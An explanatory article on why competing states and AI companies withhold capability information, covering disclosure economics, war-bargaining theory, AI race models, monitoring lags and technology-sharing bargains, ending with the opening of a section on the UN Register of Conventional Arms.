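# Why Competing States and Companies Withhold Capability Information, and What Makes Voluntary Disclosure Hold

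## Why competitors withhold what they know about their own capabilities

Capability information means facts about what an actor's weapons, AI models or research programmes can do, how fast they are improving, or how they have failed. States and companies competing over a technology usually have much more of this information about themselves than their rivals do, and they often gain by keeping it to themselves. Some still disclose it voluntarily, meaning that no enforceable rule compels them to, though politics, reputation or the threat of regulation may press them to. Governments report arms transfers, pilots report near misses, and AI developers report test results. Such reporting tends to be patchy even where every competitor would be safer if all took part.

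Suppose two rivals are developing the same technology, and one finds that its newest system can do something no earlier system could. The harm it risks by reporting depends on the kind of information it discloses. If it reports its current level of capability, the rival learns what it has to match. It could also report the capability gap, the distance between leader and follower, but it can only estimate the gap unless the rival reports too. If it reports its rate of progress, the rival learns how much time is left. Reporting a dangerous capability, such as skill at breaking into computer networks, lets others prepare defences but also reveals that the capability is possible. Reporting an incident, such as a leak or an accident, lets others learn from it to the reporter's disadvantage.

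The audience also matters. A rival can copy the capability, counter it, or speed up its own work. A government can regulate the reporter, buy from it or protect it. Public disclosure reaches investors, voters and possible recruits, but it also reaches rivals. The decision to disclose therefore depends largely on who reports what to whom, what the reporter could lose, what it gets in return, and who can check whether the report is true.

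### Unravelling

Economic theory gives one reason to expect candour even between parties with opposed interests. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that a seller who can prove a product's quality at no cost will end up disclosing it, good or bad. Harbaugh and To (2005) explain that an actor has to disclose mediocre and even bad news because silence would suggest something worse. One actor after another therefore discloses, a process economists call unravelling.

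Suppose capability is measured on a scale from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. Each actor knows its own value, but observers know only the scale. An actor can prove its value or stay silent, and observers assume a silent actor has the average value of all the silent ones. If only actors above 90 disclosed, the silent would average 45, so everyone between 45 and 90 would do better to disclose. Once they do, the average among the silent falls to 22.5. Those between 22.5 and 45 then disclose too, and the average falls to about 11. This continues until only an actor at the very bottom has nothing to gain by disclosing. Smith makes the same argument with students' grades in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford teaching notes, and proves that full disclosure is the only equilibrium.

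This changes when disclosing has a cost, *c*. If *T* is the lowest value that anyone discloses, an actor at *T* must be indifferent between disclosing and withholding, so its value minus the cost, *T* − *c*, equals the average of all values below *T*. On this scale that average is *T*/2, so *T* = 2*c*.

| Cost of disclosing | Who stays silent | Credit the silent receive | Average cost per actor |
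|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | almost nobody | near 0 | 0 |
| 10 | those below 20 | 10 | 8 |
| 30 | those below 60 | 30 | 12 |
| 50 or more | everyone | 50 | 0 |

If disclosure carries a penalty of 30, an actor with a capability of 55 keeps quiet, and observers cannot tell it from an actor with a capability of 5. Silence therefore becomes a weaker sign of low capability, and the weaker that sign is, the more actors stay silent.

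The last column reflects another point in Smith's notes. Disclosure moves credit from weak actors to strong ones without changing the average, so any harm it does to those who disclose is a net loss for the actors as a group. Before learning their own values, they would all prefer a binding promise that nobody will disclose anything. Outsiders may disagree, since a disclosure that harms the reporter can still be useful to everyone else.

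### Why the result fails between rivals

The cost in the table could be an auditor's fee, but between competitors it is mostly the damage from informing the other side, which accountants call a proprietary cost. Robert Verrecchia built a disclosure cost into the model in 1983, and in *Essays on Disclosure*, his 2001 survey of the field, he described proprietary cost as arguably the most compelling explanation for this kind of silence. Company behaviour is consistent with that explanation. Research cited in Smith's notes shows that firms redact contracts they must file with the American securities regulator, and that managers on calls with investors sometimes refuse to answer questions about amounts, places and dates.

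The simplifying assumption that disclosure harms every competitor equally is doubtful in a race, where the leader has the most to give away. Smith distinguishes cases by how a firm's good news affects its competitors. If the news is bad for them and they cut back, as when a firm reveals a private technical advance, disclosure helps the firm with both investors and rivals, and unravelling returns. If the news is good for them too, as when a firm reveals strong demand for a product they all sell, disclosure attracts competition, so firms tend to keep quiet. Darrough (1993) likewise points out that telling competitors does not always reduce a firm's profit, and that firms sometimes do better by sharing information and coordinating. A technical breakthrough in a race could fit either of Smith's cases, because revealing it might persuade a rival to give up or show the rival which approach works.

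Actors can also stay silent when observers doubt that they have anything to report. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information even when it would not help a competitor. In his model, some managers have no information and cannot prove it. Managers with bad news can stay silent and pass for uninformed ones, who are average as a group. On the scale from 0 to 100, if an actor has a one in ten chance of having nothing to report, every informed actor below about 24 can stay silent, even with no disclosure cost. If the chance is one in two, the cut-off rises to about 41. The cut-off always stays below the average of 50, so this kind of doubt lets actors hide only below-average news.

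Competitors in a technology race can easily hide whether they have anything to disclose, because outsiders often do not know whether a laboratory has run a particular test, or whether a weapons programme exists at all. A competitor can also choose not to find out. A laboratory that must publish whatever it finds has a reason not to run the test, and Verrecchia's survey cites work by Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) on how a duty to report affects the incentive to gather information.

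All of this assumes that disclosures are true. Dye (1986), in *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, defends the assumption for companies by arguing that managers learn about their firms from budgets, which others can read. When readers can check a statement, even a vague one is informative. If an actor truthfully says that its capability is "at least 60", a sceptical reader treats it as 60, so an actor at 75 has a reason to be more exact. States, however, do not show their adversaries the records of their weapons programmes. When nobody can check a claim, readers cannot infer a minimum capability from it, because an actor at 20 can claim 60 as easily as an actor at 75 can.

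The political scientist James Fearon proved a version of this for states in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). In his model, one state decides how much to demand of another without knowing how strong the other is or how much it minds fighting. The second state may first announce anything it likes. If a fierce announcement led the first state to demand less, every opponent would make one, including the weak ones, so it would carry no information. The first state therefore ignores the announcement, and the risk of war is the same as it would be without one. Announcements can still carry some information where interests overlap enough, as Verrecchia notes of related models in economics, but rivals in a race are unlikely to meet that condition.

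A state's statement is more credible when it involves a sacrifice or risk that a weaker state would not accept. Fearon's examples are building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, supporting troops abroad, and making promises that would damage a leader politically at home if they proved false. Inspection can also make a statement more credible, but enough access to check a report may also expose what the reporting party needs to protect.

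Finally, an actor may want to look strong to one audience and weak to another. Reporting high profits may impress investors but also attract new competitors. Smith reports a model by Wagenhofer (1990) in which, in some equilibria, a firm facing this kind of threat discloses only middling results, hiding bad news from investors and the best news from whoever might act on it. Some organisations do withhold their best results. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018), Luca and Smith (2015) found that top business schools are the least likely to disclose their rankings and mid-ranked schools the most likely, while a study of restaurants found that those with the highest hygiene ratings do not disclose them. Fear of competitors is not the obvious motive in either case. A famous school may simply not need to mention its rank, in which case its silence doesn't mean it is hiding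 anything.

### Motives to conceal

Fearon asked why states go to war when some settlement would leave both sides better off. In principle, they could share what they know, agree on who would probably win, and bargain from there. He argued that states want to avoid war but also want to do well in the bargaining, and these aims conflict. A state may exaggerate its strength to win concessions or deter a challenge. It may hide its strength because disclosure would make it vulnerable or spoil a first strike. It may also hide its willingness to fight so that it does not look like the aggressor, as the German chancellor did in July 1914 when he concealed how firmly Germany supported Austria.

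Fearon's example of hidden capabilities is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, and most European observers agreed. The Japanese chief of staff put his own side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. The two estimates add up to well over 100 per cent, largely because only Japan knew how much a decade of reform and training had improved its army, and it had far better intelligence on Russian forces in the region. Japan repeatedly offered compromises, but Russia was confident of its strength and conceded little. Fearon argues that Japan did not reveal what it knew because the Russians had no reason to believe claims about the quality of Japanese troops, and because explaining how it planned to win would have lowered its chance of winning.

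The first reason is open to dispute. Lindsey (2015) argues in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* that soldiers and leaders have historically found many ways to reveal their capabilities credibly and at little cost. If he is right, the second reason explains most of the withholding. Japan could perhaps have convinced the Russians, but doing so would have meant showing them things it needed to keep secret.

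Fearon conceded that nobody had yet worked out the theory of why states conceal capabilities, but his own model contains one motive. If an opponent knows a state's strength and costs of fighting, it can offer that state just enough to keep it from fighting, so the state benefits from some uncertainty. *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (Meirowitz and Sartori 2008) models two states that start with no secrets, invest in arms, and then bargain. Across a large class of such models, states have an incentive to keep each other guessing about exactly how much they have armed, even though this creates a risk of war. Meirowitz and Sartori use this result to explain why states spend heavily on military secrecy and why they often disagree about the balance of power. In their account, states create secrecy on purpose, so it is harder to remove than a mere lack of communication channels.

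A state may also hide a capability while building it to avoid being attacked before it is finished. Monteiro, in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, summarises a model he built with Alexandre Debs, in which a state considers a military investment that would shift power quickly and by a large amount. If adversaries could see the investment perfectly, they would attack before it matured. Knowing this, the state would not invest, and peace would hold. A state that wants the capability anyway has to build it in secret. Disclosure is most dangerous midway through the programme, when the rival would know enough to be alarmed and still have time to act.

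Some capabilities also stop working once the other side knows about them. Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, call these clandestine capabilities. An adversary has to know about such a capability to be impressed by it, but that knowledge may let it find countermeasures. An unpatched software flaw is one example, since it is useful to an attacker only until the other side learns of it and repairs it. By contrast, a new aircraft engine remains an advantage even after a rival reads its specifications, because the rival still has to build one.

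### Motives to reveal

A capability can deter only adversaries who know about it. Montgomery (2019), in *Signals of strength*, argues that military power is hard to judge from outside, so deterring enemies and reassuring allies can require demonstrating it. Green and Long found that states in long peacetime competitions reveal a secret capability more readily when they could replace it if it were lost, and when they doubt that the adversary can counter it. American officials have also begun to talk about cyber operations, which they used to keep secret as a matter of habit. Defense One's *Why US Officials Are Revealing More about Cyber Ops* (2020) explains the change as costly signalling, an effort to show resolve by giving something up.

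A state may also reveal a weapon to make a rival spend money. *Selective Disclosure*, published by the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (a Washington research institute), treats the choice of what to show, when and how as a tool of great-power competition. An article in War on the Rocks counts the unveiling of the American B-2 and F-117 stealth aircraft among the successes of this approach against the Soviet Union. The approach is meant to make adversaries doubt their own forces and waste resources. Because a state practicing selective disclosure reveals only the evidence that serves it, an observer who has seen many revelations still does not know what the state has withheld.

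Companies have their own reasons to disclose capabilities. Signs of progress attract investors, and a company has little reason to withhold such news when it would also discourage competitors. In AI, attracting recruits may matter as much as attracting investors. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, note that AI scientists strongly prefer to share knowledge openly, so a laboratory that publishes nothing may find it harder to hire them. But they also expect secrecy to become more tempting as the rewards grow.

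Companies also report bad news more often than the simple models predict. Smith's notes suggest two reasons. A reputation for candour has value later, and a firm that withholds bad news may be sued. Both reasons apply only if the truth eventually comes out, so a state that can hide a capability for decades has neither reason to disclose it.

In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, public knowledge of capabilities lowers the risk of disaster in some races and raises it in others, so none of these motives is proof that disclosure makes a race safer.

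### Free riding and assurance

Even an actor with nothing to hide from its rivals may choose not to report its capabilities. Suppose each of ten actors gains 1 from every report filed, including its own, and loses 4 by filing. If all ten report, each gains 10 and loses 4, for a net of 6. If one stops reporting, it still gains 9 from the other reports and loses nothing, for a net of 9, while the other nine net 5 each. If all ten stop for the same reason, everyone gets 0.

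This is free riding, benefiting from others' reports while withholding one's own. An actor gains 1 from its own report but loses 4 by making it, a net loss of 3 whatever the other nine do. The same report has a total benefit of 10 to the group. Incident reports fit this pattern well, because every operator of similar equipment can learn from an accident, while the embarrassment and legal exposure fall on the operator that had it.

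An assurance problem looks similar from outside but has a different structure. Suppose now that the reports are useful only as a complete set, because one missing report could hide the programme that everyone worries about. Each actor gains 10 if all ten report and nothing otherwise, and filing still reduces an actor's payoff by 4. The table compares the two cases for a single actor.

| Others who report | Free riding: report | Free riding: stay silent | Assurance: report | Assurance: stay silent |
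|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 5 | −4 | 0 |
| 9 | 6 | 9 | 6 | 0 |

In the assurance case, each actor would report if it were sure that all the others would, and none would want to quit once everyone had joined. But reporting is worthwhile for an actor only if it believes there is more than a 40 per cent chance that all nine others will report. Even if each of the nine independently has a 90 per cent chance of reporting, the chance that they all do is only about 39 per cent, so a cautious actor stays out.

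With two actors the doubt is much smaller, because each needs only to believe there is more than a 40 per cent chance that the other will report. Fearon makes a similar point about war, in reply to scholars who describe surprise attack as a "stag hunt", an assurance problem in which each state would attack only if it expected the other to. He argues that talking should easily resolve such a problem, and that a small number of states would be unlikely to miss the better outcome if coordination were the only obstacle. So when two rivals fail to exchange information, motives to conceal are a more likely cause than a lack of assurance.

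The two problems need different remedies. Evidence that others are actually filing can solve an assurance problem, but it does not reduce free riding, because silence remains as attractive after nine others have reported as it was before. Reducing free riding requires changing the incentives, for instance by making filing less burdensome, penalizing silence, or letting only those who file read what others filed.

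Repeated dealings can change the payoffs too. Suppose the ten actors meet every year, and all stop reporting for good once anyone quits. A quitter then gets 9 once and nothing afterwards, whereas an actor that keeps reporting gets 6 every year. Reporting is the better choice for any actor that values next year's payoff at more than a third of this year's. But this works only if the actors meet again. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight, but who cannot trust one another because the one who is shot in the back cannot retaliate. A race in which one large lead ends the contest is similar. The threat to stop reporting also requires that the others notice when someone quits, and they may not notice if the quitter could plausibly have had nothing to report.

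## What race models say about revealing capabilities

A race model is a simplified mathematical description of a technology race. Each competitor chooses how much safety to give up for speed, and the modeller works out what each would choose given what it knows about its rivals. Such models can help show whether a race would become safer if the rivals learned one another's capabilities, which can't be inferred from their motives for secrecy alone.

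Emery-Xu and colleagues describe two states racing to build a dangerous new military technology. Each state has a fixed research capability *x*, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. It then chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows it down, so its performance in the race is *x* − *s*. The winner uses the technology, which works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster worth 0 to both states. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − η to the loser, where η is enmity, or how much a state minds losing. When η is 1, a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

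The state with the better performance is likelier to win, but luck also plays a part. If its lead in performance is *d*, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + e^(−*md*))

where *m* is decisiveness, meaning how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. At *m* = 0 the race is a coin toss, and as *m* grows without limit the better performer always wins. The table shows what this does to a lead of 0.1. The last column, worked out from the model's equations, gives the safety level that two equally capable states choose when each knows the other's capability and enmity is 0.9. That level is 2/(*m*η), up to a maximum of 1.

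| Decisiveness *m* | Chance that a lead of 0.1 wins | Safety chosen by two equal states |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 1.00 |
| 6 | 65% | 0.37 |
| 20 | 88% | 0.11 |

At a decisiveness of 1, a state gains so little by cutting corners that both states take every precaution. At a decisiveness of 20, both cut safety by the same amount, so neither gains an advantage, and the chance that the technology works safely is only 11 per cent.

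Decisiveness is hard to measure, but Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to rise as researchers become surer of what a project requires. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing key results on fission. By 1942, the American and British governments knew much better what a bomb would take. American spending then grew enormously, and the project went ahead with its first test even though Edward Teller, one of its physicists, had feared a bomb might ignite the atmosphere.

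### Close rivals and distant ones

In this model, the effect of revealing capabilities depends on how close the states turn out to be. If they are far apart, they compete less, because the leader can be careful without losing its lead and the laggard has little hope of catching up. States that find they are close take fewer safety precautions to get ahead.

Both effects are easiest to see when the race is perfectly decisive. If each state knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of *x*/(1 + η). Stronger states choose more safety because they expect to win anyway. If both capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is the capability gap divided by η, up to a maximum of 1. The laggard is willing to cut its own safety until winning would be worth no more to it than losing, so the leader has to cut enough to stay ahead of that. The closer the laggard is, the more the leader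 has to cut. With enmity at 0.9, the formulas give these results:

| Capabilities of the two states | Winner's safety, private information | Winner's safety, public information |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 and 0.1 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| 1.0 and 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| 0.2 and 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

Making capabilities public removes the risk in the first race. In the second, it lowers the chance of a safe outcome from 53 to 11 per cent. The third race is dangerous whether or not capabilities are public. Even when they are secret, a weak state assumes it is probably behind its rival and takes risks to catch up.

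*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) studied the perfectly decisive race and found that when enmity is high, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat that model as a special case of their own and show that the result can reverse once luck matters. In their main example, with enmity at 0.9 and μ at 1.44, public information is riskier only when decisiveness is above about 6, and safer below that. As luck becomes more important, close rivals quickly regain their caution because cutting corners no longer wins them the race. Weak states that do not know where they stand are slower to change.

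The result also depends on how widely capabilities vary. With the same enmity and μ, averaging the perfectly decisive formulas over every possible pair of states gives a disaster risk of about 49.5 per cent whether capabilities are public or private. If the maximum capability were 1.9, making capabilities public would raise the risk from about 33 to 40 per cent, and if it were 1.0, doing so would lower the risk slightly. A government deciding whether to disclose would have no obvious way to measure this range.

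Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider states that do not know their own capability. This is never riskier than when each state knows only its own capability, and in the perfectly decisive version of the main example the risk falls to 20 per cent. A state that does not know whether it is ahead or behind has less reason to gamble. However, real states usually know something about their own programmes, so this case is mainly a benchmark.

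The historical evidence for the model is weaker than the mathematics. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the late 1950s as an example of secrecy making a race more dangerous. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of mass-producing missiles, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to catch up. In 1961 American officials learned that the Soviet Union had 4 intercontinental missiles, while the United States had 40. But the United States still built more than 1,000 by 1965, which is hard to explain if mistaken beliefs about the gap were driving the race.

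As an example of publicity making a race more dangerous, they cite the launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in October 1957, which led the United States to hurry its own satellite into orbit within four months. The timing does fit in this case. They also argue that South Africa avoided a race by building its nuclear weapons in secret. But the superpowers that opposed the programme were far ahead of South Africa, so this is a poor example of two close rivals.

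### Who would choose to disclose

In all of these comparisons, the modeller decides who knows what. States cannot choose to reveal their capabilities or spy on each other, and everything they learn is true. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge this and leave voluntary disclosure and espionage to later work. Their results therefore show whether disclosure would help, but not whether anyone would choose it.

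The payoffs suggest that states would reveal capabilities selectively. In the perfectly decisive race between states with capabilities of 1.0 and 0.9, the leader wins either way, but its chance of enjoying the prize is 53 per cent if capabilities are private and 11 per cent if they are public. A leader would therefore prefer to keep both capabilities hidden if it suspects that its rival is close, and to have both known if it is confident of a large gap. The laggard may disagree in each case, and neither state can be sure of the gap before deciding.

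The effect of disclosure also depends on whether competitors reveal how capable they are or the research that made them so, because only publishing the research gives away the leader's advantage. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, studies the disclosure of research in a model of three AI laboratories competing for a commercial prize. Each laboratory gains from arriving earlier but bears only part of the catastrophic risk that its speed adds.

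If the three laboratories in Gan's model published all their capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each laboratory's research would advance all three. Each would then bear all the risk that its own research added, which would lead them to slow to the pace they would have chosen together. Racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, while laboratories under a common rule take 69 months.

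Those durations describe a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan takes the 18 months, and the 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan notes that real laboratories release their work late and keep some of it private, and that foreign rivals can read whatever they publish. The incentive problem also remains, because a laboratory that expects to win would give up its chance of a larger share of the prize by sharing its work.

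### Deployment lag and secret racing

The states in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model choose their safety levels once. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), two companies can instead adjust their speed of development continuously, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). Safety measures advance at a fixed speed *g*, which is slower than racing. Both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, but only while the more capable company is above the level that safety measures can handle.

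Pacing means holding development to the speed at which safety measures advance. Both companies may prefer joint pacing to a race, but each would also like to get ahead while the other paces. If each can see immediately when the other speeds up, it can race too, and that threat may be enough to keep both pacing.

A deployment lag, the time between when a company builds a capability internally and when rivals can see it, weakens the threat. If the lag is *L*, a company can race for that long before its rival sees anything, gaining a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*. The rival may then race too, but it cannot close the gap, because neither company can go faster than full speed.

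Fudenberg and Koh compare the value of pacing with the value of racing in secret. Each company's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at rate β, and it discounts future profit at rate *r*. Measured in units of current profit, pacing forever is worth

*P*(0) = 1 / (*r* − *g*(α − β))

A company that starts racing while its rival paces gets

*B*(*L*) = ∫₀ᴸ e^(−(*r* − α + β*g*)*t* − Λ(*t*)) d*t* + e^(β(1 − *g*)*L*) ∫_L^∞ e^(−(*r* − α + β)*t* − Λ(*t*)) d*t*

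Time *t* starts when the first products of the secret race reach the market, and Λ(*t*) is the disaster risk accumulated since then. The first integral covers the period in which the rival's products still reflect pacing, and the second covers the period after the rival has responded, when both are racing. The factor in front of the second integral, e^(β(1 − *g*)*L*), is the lasting benefit of the head start and grows with the lag. In the middle range of risk, where the companies hold back because of the threat of a race, pacing can last only if *B*(*L*) is no greater than *P*(0).

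A simple case shows how much the lag matters. Take *r* = 1, α = 1, β = 0.5 and *g* = 0.5, and suppose that the hazard, the rate at which disaster strikes, is a constant *h* whenever capability is above the safe level. Pacing is then worth 1.33. Setting *B*(*L*) equal to that and solving gives the longest lag at which pacing can last:

*L*\* = ln[3 / (4 − 16*h*²)] / (*h* + 0.25)

The table applies this formula and Fudenberg and Koh's conditions for low and high hazards. The numbers are calculated from their equations, not taken from an example in the paper.

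| Hazard *h* | Lags at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| 0.25 or less | none |
| 0.3 | up to about 0.29 |
| 0.4 | up to about 1.13 |
| 0.45 | up to about 1.96 |
| 0.5 or more | any |

At a hazard of 0.3 and a lag of 0.1, secret racing is worth about 1.28, which is less than pacing is worth. At a lag of 1, it is worth about 1.49, and pacing breaks down. The unit of time is arbitrary, so the table shows a pattern, and its lags can't be read as months or years.

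The lag matters only in the middle of the table, where the hazard is moderate. Disclosure matters there because each company would pace if it could be sure of detecting soon enough that the other had started racing. When the hazard is low, both companies earn more by racing together than by pacing, so they would not slow down even with better information about each other. When it is high, the danger alone deters a company from racing ahead of a rival that paces, even if nobody would notice for a long time.

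Even with a short lag, disclosure does not guarantee restraint. Joint racing remains an equilibrium at every lag because the faster company determines how far capability runs ahead of safety, so a company that slows down alone gives up profit without reducing the danger. A shorter lag makes pacing possible, but each company still has to expect it of the other.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for instance through an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with continuing access to the company. Each company would give up the chance of a secret head start in return for its rival's restraint. That restraint is a clearer reward for reporting than any in the earlier models, but it depends on the rival believing the report.

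Several assumptions limit the result. One, in the version with a lag, is that an internal model earns nothing and endangers nobody until it is deployed. That is doubtful for AI, since companies use unreleased models in their own research. Fudenberg and Koh's source for the gap between internal and public capabilities, a report by the testing organisation METR, assesses risks from AI agents used inside companies. If internal use is dangerous, secret racing harms the racer sooner and looks less attractive than in the table, but it also exposes the public to a hidden danger.

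The model also has only two companies, and both know the hazard. A third company that kept racing would set the level of danger by itself, even if the other two paced. Disagreement about the hazard would be just as serious. In the worked case, a company that estimates the hazard at 0.2 would race whatever its rival did, while one that estimates it at 0.5 would be willing to pace at any lag. The model is pessimistic in one respect, because its companies count only their own lost profits as the cost of a disaster. Pacing would be easier to sustain if they also cared about the harm to everyone else.

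### How quickly rivals learn that someone has stopped

*Racing to Ruin*, a companion paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), studies a simpler kind of disclosure, in which a company need only learn whether its rival has stopped. In its model, two companies advance at full speed until they stop permanently. The danger comes from pushing the technology further, so it disappears once both have stopped. Beyond a certain level of technology, each company would rather stop if the other also stops.

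If each company sees the other's decision immediately, neither goes past that level, because a company that stops knows its rival will see this and stop too. If the news arrives after a random delay, the company that stops first keeps losing ground and remains exposed to disaster until its rival learns that it has stopped. When the average delay is long enough, the worst equilibrium is one in which neither company ever stops and disaster is certain, though there may be others.

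In the paper's numerical example, continued racing brings disaster after 1 unit of time on average, but racing forever is an equilibrium only if news of a stop takes more than 15 units on average to arrive. If news arrives faster, both companies eventually stop. They go somewhat past the level at which they would stop under perfect monitoring, because each still prefers to stop second. Once monitoring is fast enough, the upper bound on this overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the average delay.

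All of this assumes that each company knows the other is rational. Fudenberg and Koh then allow that the rival may be a type that never stops, whatever it learns. In this case, faster monitoring encourages a company to stop first, because a rational rival will follow sooner. But a company also loses less by racing until it has proof that the rival has stopped, and this can ruin a plan for both to stop on the same date.

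As monitoring improves, the second effect can dominate over part of the range, so some improvement in transparency can be worse than none. In the paper's example, the odds that a rival is rational are 0.09 (a probability of about 8 per cent). Two rational companies can then agree to stop together if news takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive on average. If the average delay is between about 2.3 and 0.56, that agreement fails and every equilibrium is a race to disaster. Below that, one company is willing to stop first.

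This warning about half-measures applies to a narrow range of cases. The thresholds in the example imply that the reversal occurs only if each company thinks the chance that its rival is rational is between about 7 and 12 per cent, though other numbers would move that range. Companies that trust their rivals more than this do not face the same gap between the two ways of stopping, and companies that trust them much less keep racing however quickly news arrives.

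### Warnings that rivals do not believe

In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, the companies know how dangerous the technology is. In practice, evidence of danger often comes from a competitor's tests, and that competitor may gain if everyone else slows down. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, examines this problem. In the model, two AI laboratories each have a private system for detecting signs of danger. Each decides whether to carry out a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

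A laboratory that receives a warning may suspect that the sender has exaggerated it. The credibility problem is similar to that of a state overstating its strength, although here the sender exaggerates a danger that both share. In the model, laboratories can fall into a "hysteresis trap", in which they require too high a level of risk before they act because they fear losing their place in the race. Even a compelling warning then fails to produce joint action. The model also shows that a laboratory that selects evidence to make a warning look more severe can undermine trust in everything it shares.

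A warning is most credible when the rival can come close to verifying the evidence itself. This is difficult in a race with a large capability gap, because the leader will probably encounter a new danger first and the laggard may have no comparable system to test. To judge the warning, the laggard would need access to the leader's system or to someone both sides trust.

Even a warning that everyone believes may not slow a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) considers a "warning shot", a limited disaster that makes the danger of advanced AI obvious. In that model the winner takes nearly everything, so raising the players' estimates of the danger barely reduces the pressure to deploy first, and can speed up the race. The event helps only if it is severe enough to change the payoffs, for example by leading governments to make developers liable for harm. This result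 depends heavily on the winner-takes-all assumption. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by contrast, a higher hazard favours pacing.

### Trading technology for restraint

A leading state could also share some of its discoveries with a laggard if the laggard stops pursuing the most powerful version of the technology. Stafford and Trager (2022) examine this bargain in *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary working paper. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear power and checks that they are not using it to make weapons.

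Their model has two states that build up knowledge over many rounds. Research sometimes produces a discovery and sometimes an accident that harms both states. At some unknown point, one more discovery yields transformative AI, which brings lasting benefit to the state that reaches it first and lasting harm to the other. Under the bargain, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader discovers something new, it gives the laggard one older piece of knowledge, so the gap stays the same. If either state breaks the bargain, both go back to racing.

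The leader gains a guaranteed victory and fewer accidents. The laggard gains a growing stock of tested technology without paying for research. Whether this is enough for both depends on the size of the gap. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, where winning and losing both matter a great deal, the results are as follows:

| Gap, in discoveries | Leader | Laggard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | keeps the bargain | prefers to race | race |
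| 2 | keeps the bargain | keeps the bargain | no race |
| 3 or more | prefers to race | keeps the bargain | race |

In the example, sharing works only when the laggard is two discoveries behind. A laggard one behind has too good a chance of overtaking the leader, and the leader doesn't fear a laggard three or more behind enough to keep sharing. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. With other numbers, sharing can work at more than one gap size. Higher stakes can widen the range, because the leader will give up more to be sure of winning. When Stafford and Trager cut the penalty for losing to a quarter of its value in the example, the leader was unwilling to share at any gap.

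The effect does not appear in every race. If ordinary discoveries bring only small benefits, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up without being offered anything. A leader may also keep sharing even when the gap is very large if it badly wants to avoid accidents caused by the laggard's research. But if ordinary discoveries are valuable enough, both sides race regardless of the gap.

Paying the laggard to stay out of the race can fail where sharing technology works. While the laggard takes the money and does no research, the leader pulls further ahead, until the laggard is no longer a threat and the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard can foresee this, so it has a reason to start racing before it happens. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a continuing reason to honour the deal.

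The bargain in *The IAEA Solution* can hold without perfect monitoring, as the published abstract emphasises. In one extension, the laggard can do research in secret, but the bargain can still hold if transformative AI is likely to be a long way off, or if accidents are frequent or harmful enough to make cheating unattractive. In another, the laggard cannot see whether the leader has discovered anything, so the leader promises to hand over one piece of knowledge at regular intervals. This can also work, but it is fragile because a leader who has a run of bad luck may have no knowledge left that the laggard lacks, and the laggard cannot tell whether the leader is being dishonest.

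These extensions still rely on the strong assumption that both states can count discoveries in the same units and know how far apart they are when bargaining begins. In the example, misjudging the gap by one discovery is enough to turn a workable deal into a race. Rivals that conceal their capabilities would find it hard to establish that the gap was suitable for a deal, and the leader might have to reveal a lot before it knew whether the laggard would accept.

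Stafford and Trager support their argument with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968. The first drafts only banned the spread of nuclear weapons, and many countries without them objected that this was discriminatory. American intelligence estimated that several of these countries could build a bomb within a decade. The United States and the Soviet Union then accepted provisions promising help with civilian nuclear technology. The case resembles the middle of the Goldilocks range, since the laggards were close enough to be worth bargaining with and far enough behind to want the help.

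The comparison is imperfect. The leaders already had nuclear weapons, so they had won the most important race before the bargaining began. The treaty also involved many countries, while the model has only two. Some historians deny that the treaty was a trade of this kind. The evidence on its effects is mixed. Countries that received civilian nuclear assistance were more likely to pursue weapons, but countries that joined the treaty were less likely to start a weapons programme.

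## The United Nations Register of Conventional Arms

The United Nations Register of Conventional Arms is a public record of the major weapons that countries export and import, based on reports that governments file voluntarily each year. The General Assembly created it in December 1991, a few months after the Gulf War. Iraq had bought a large arsenal from many suppliers before it invaded Kuwait in 1990, and no official international record had listed those purchases together.

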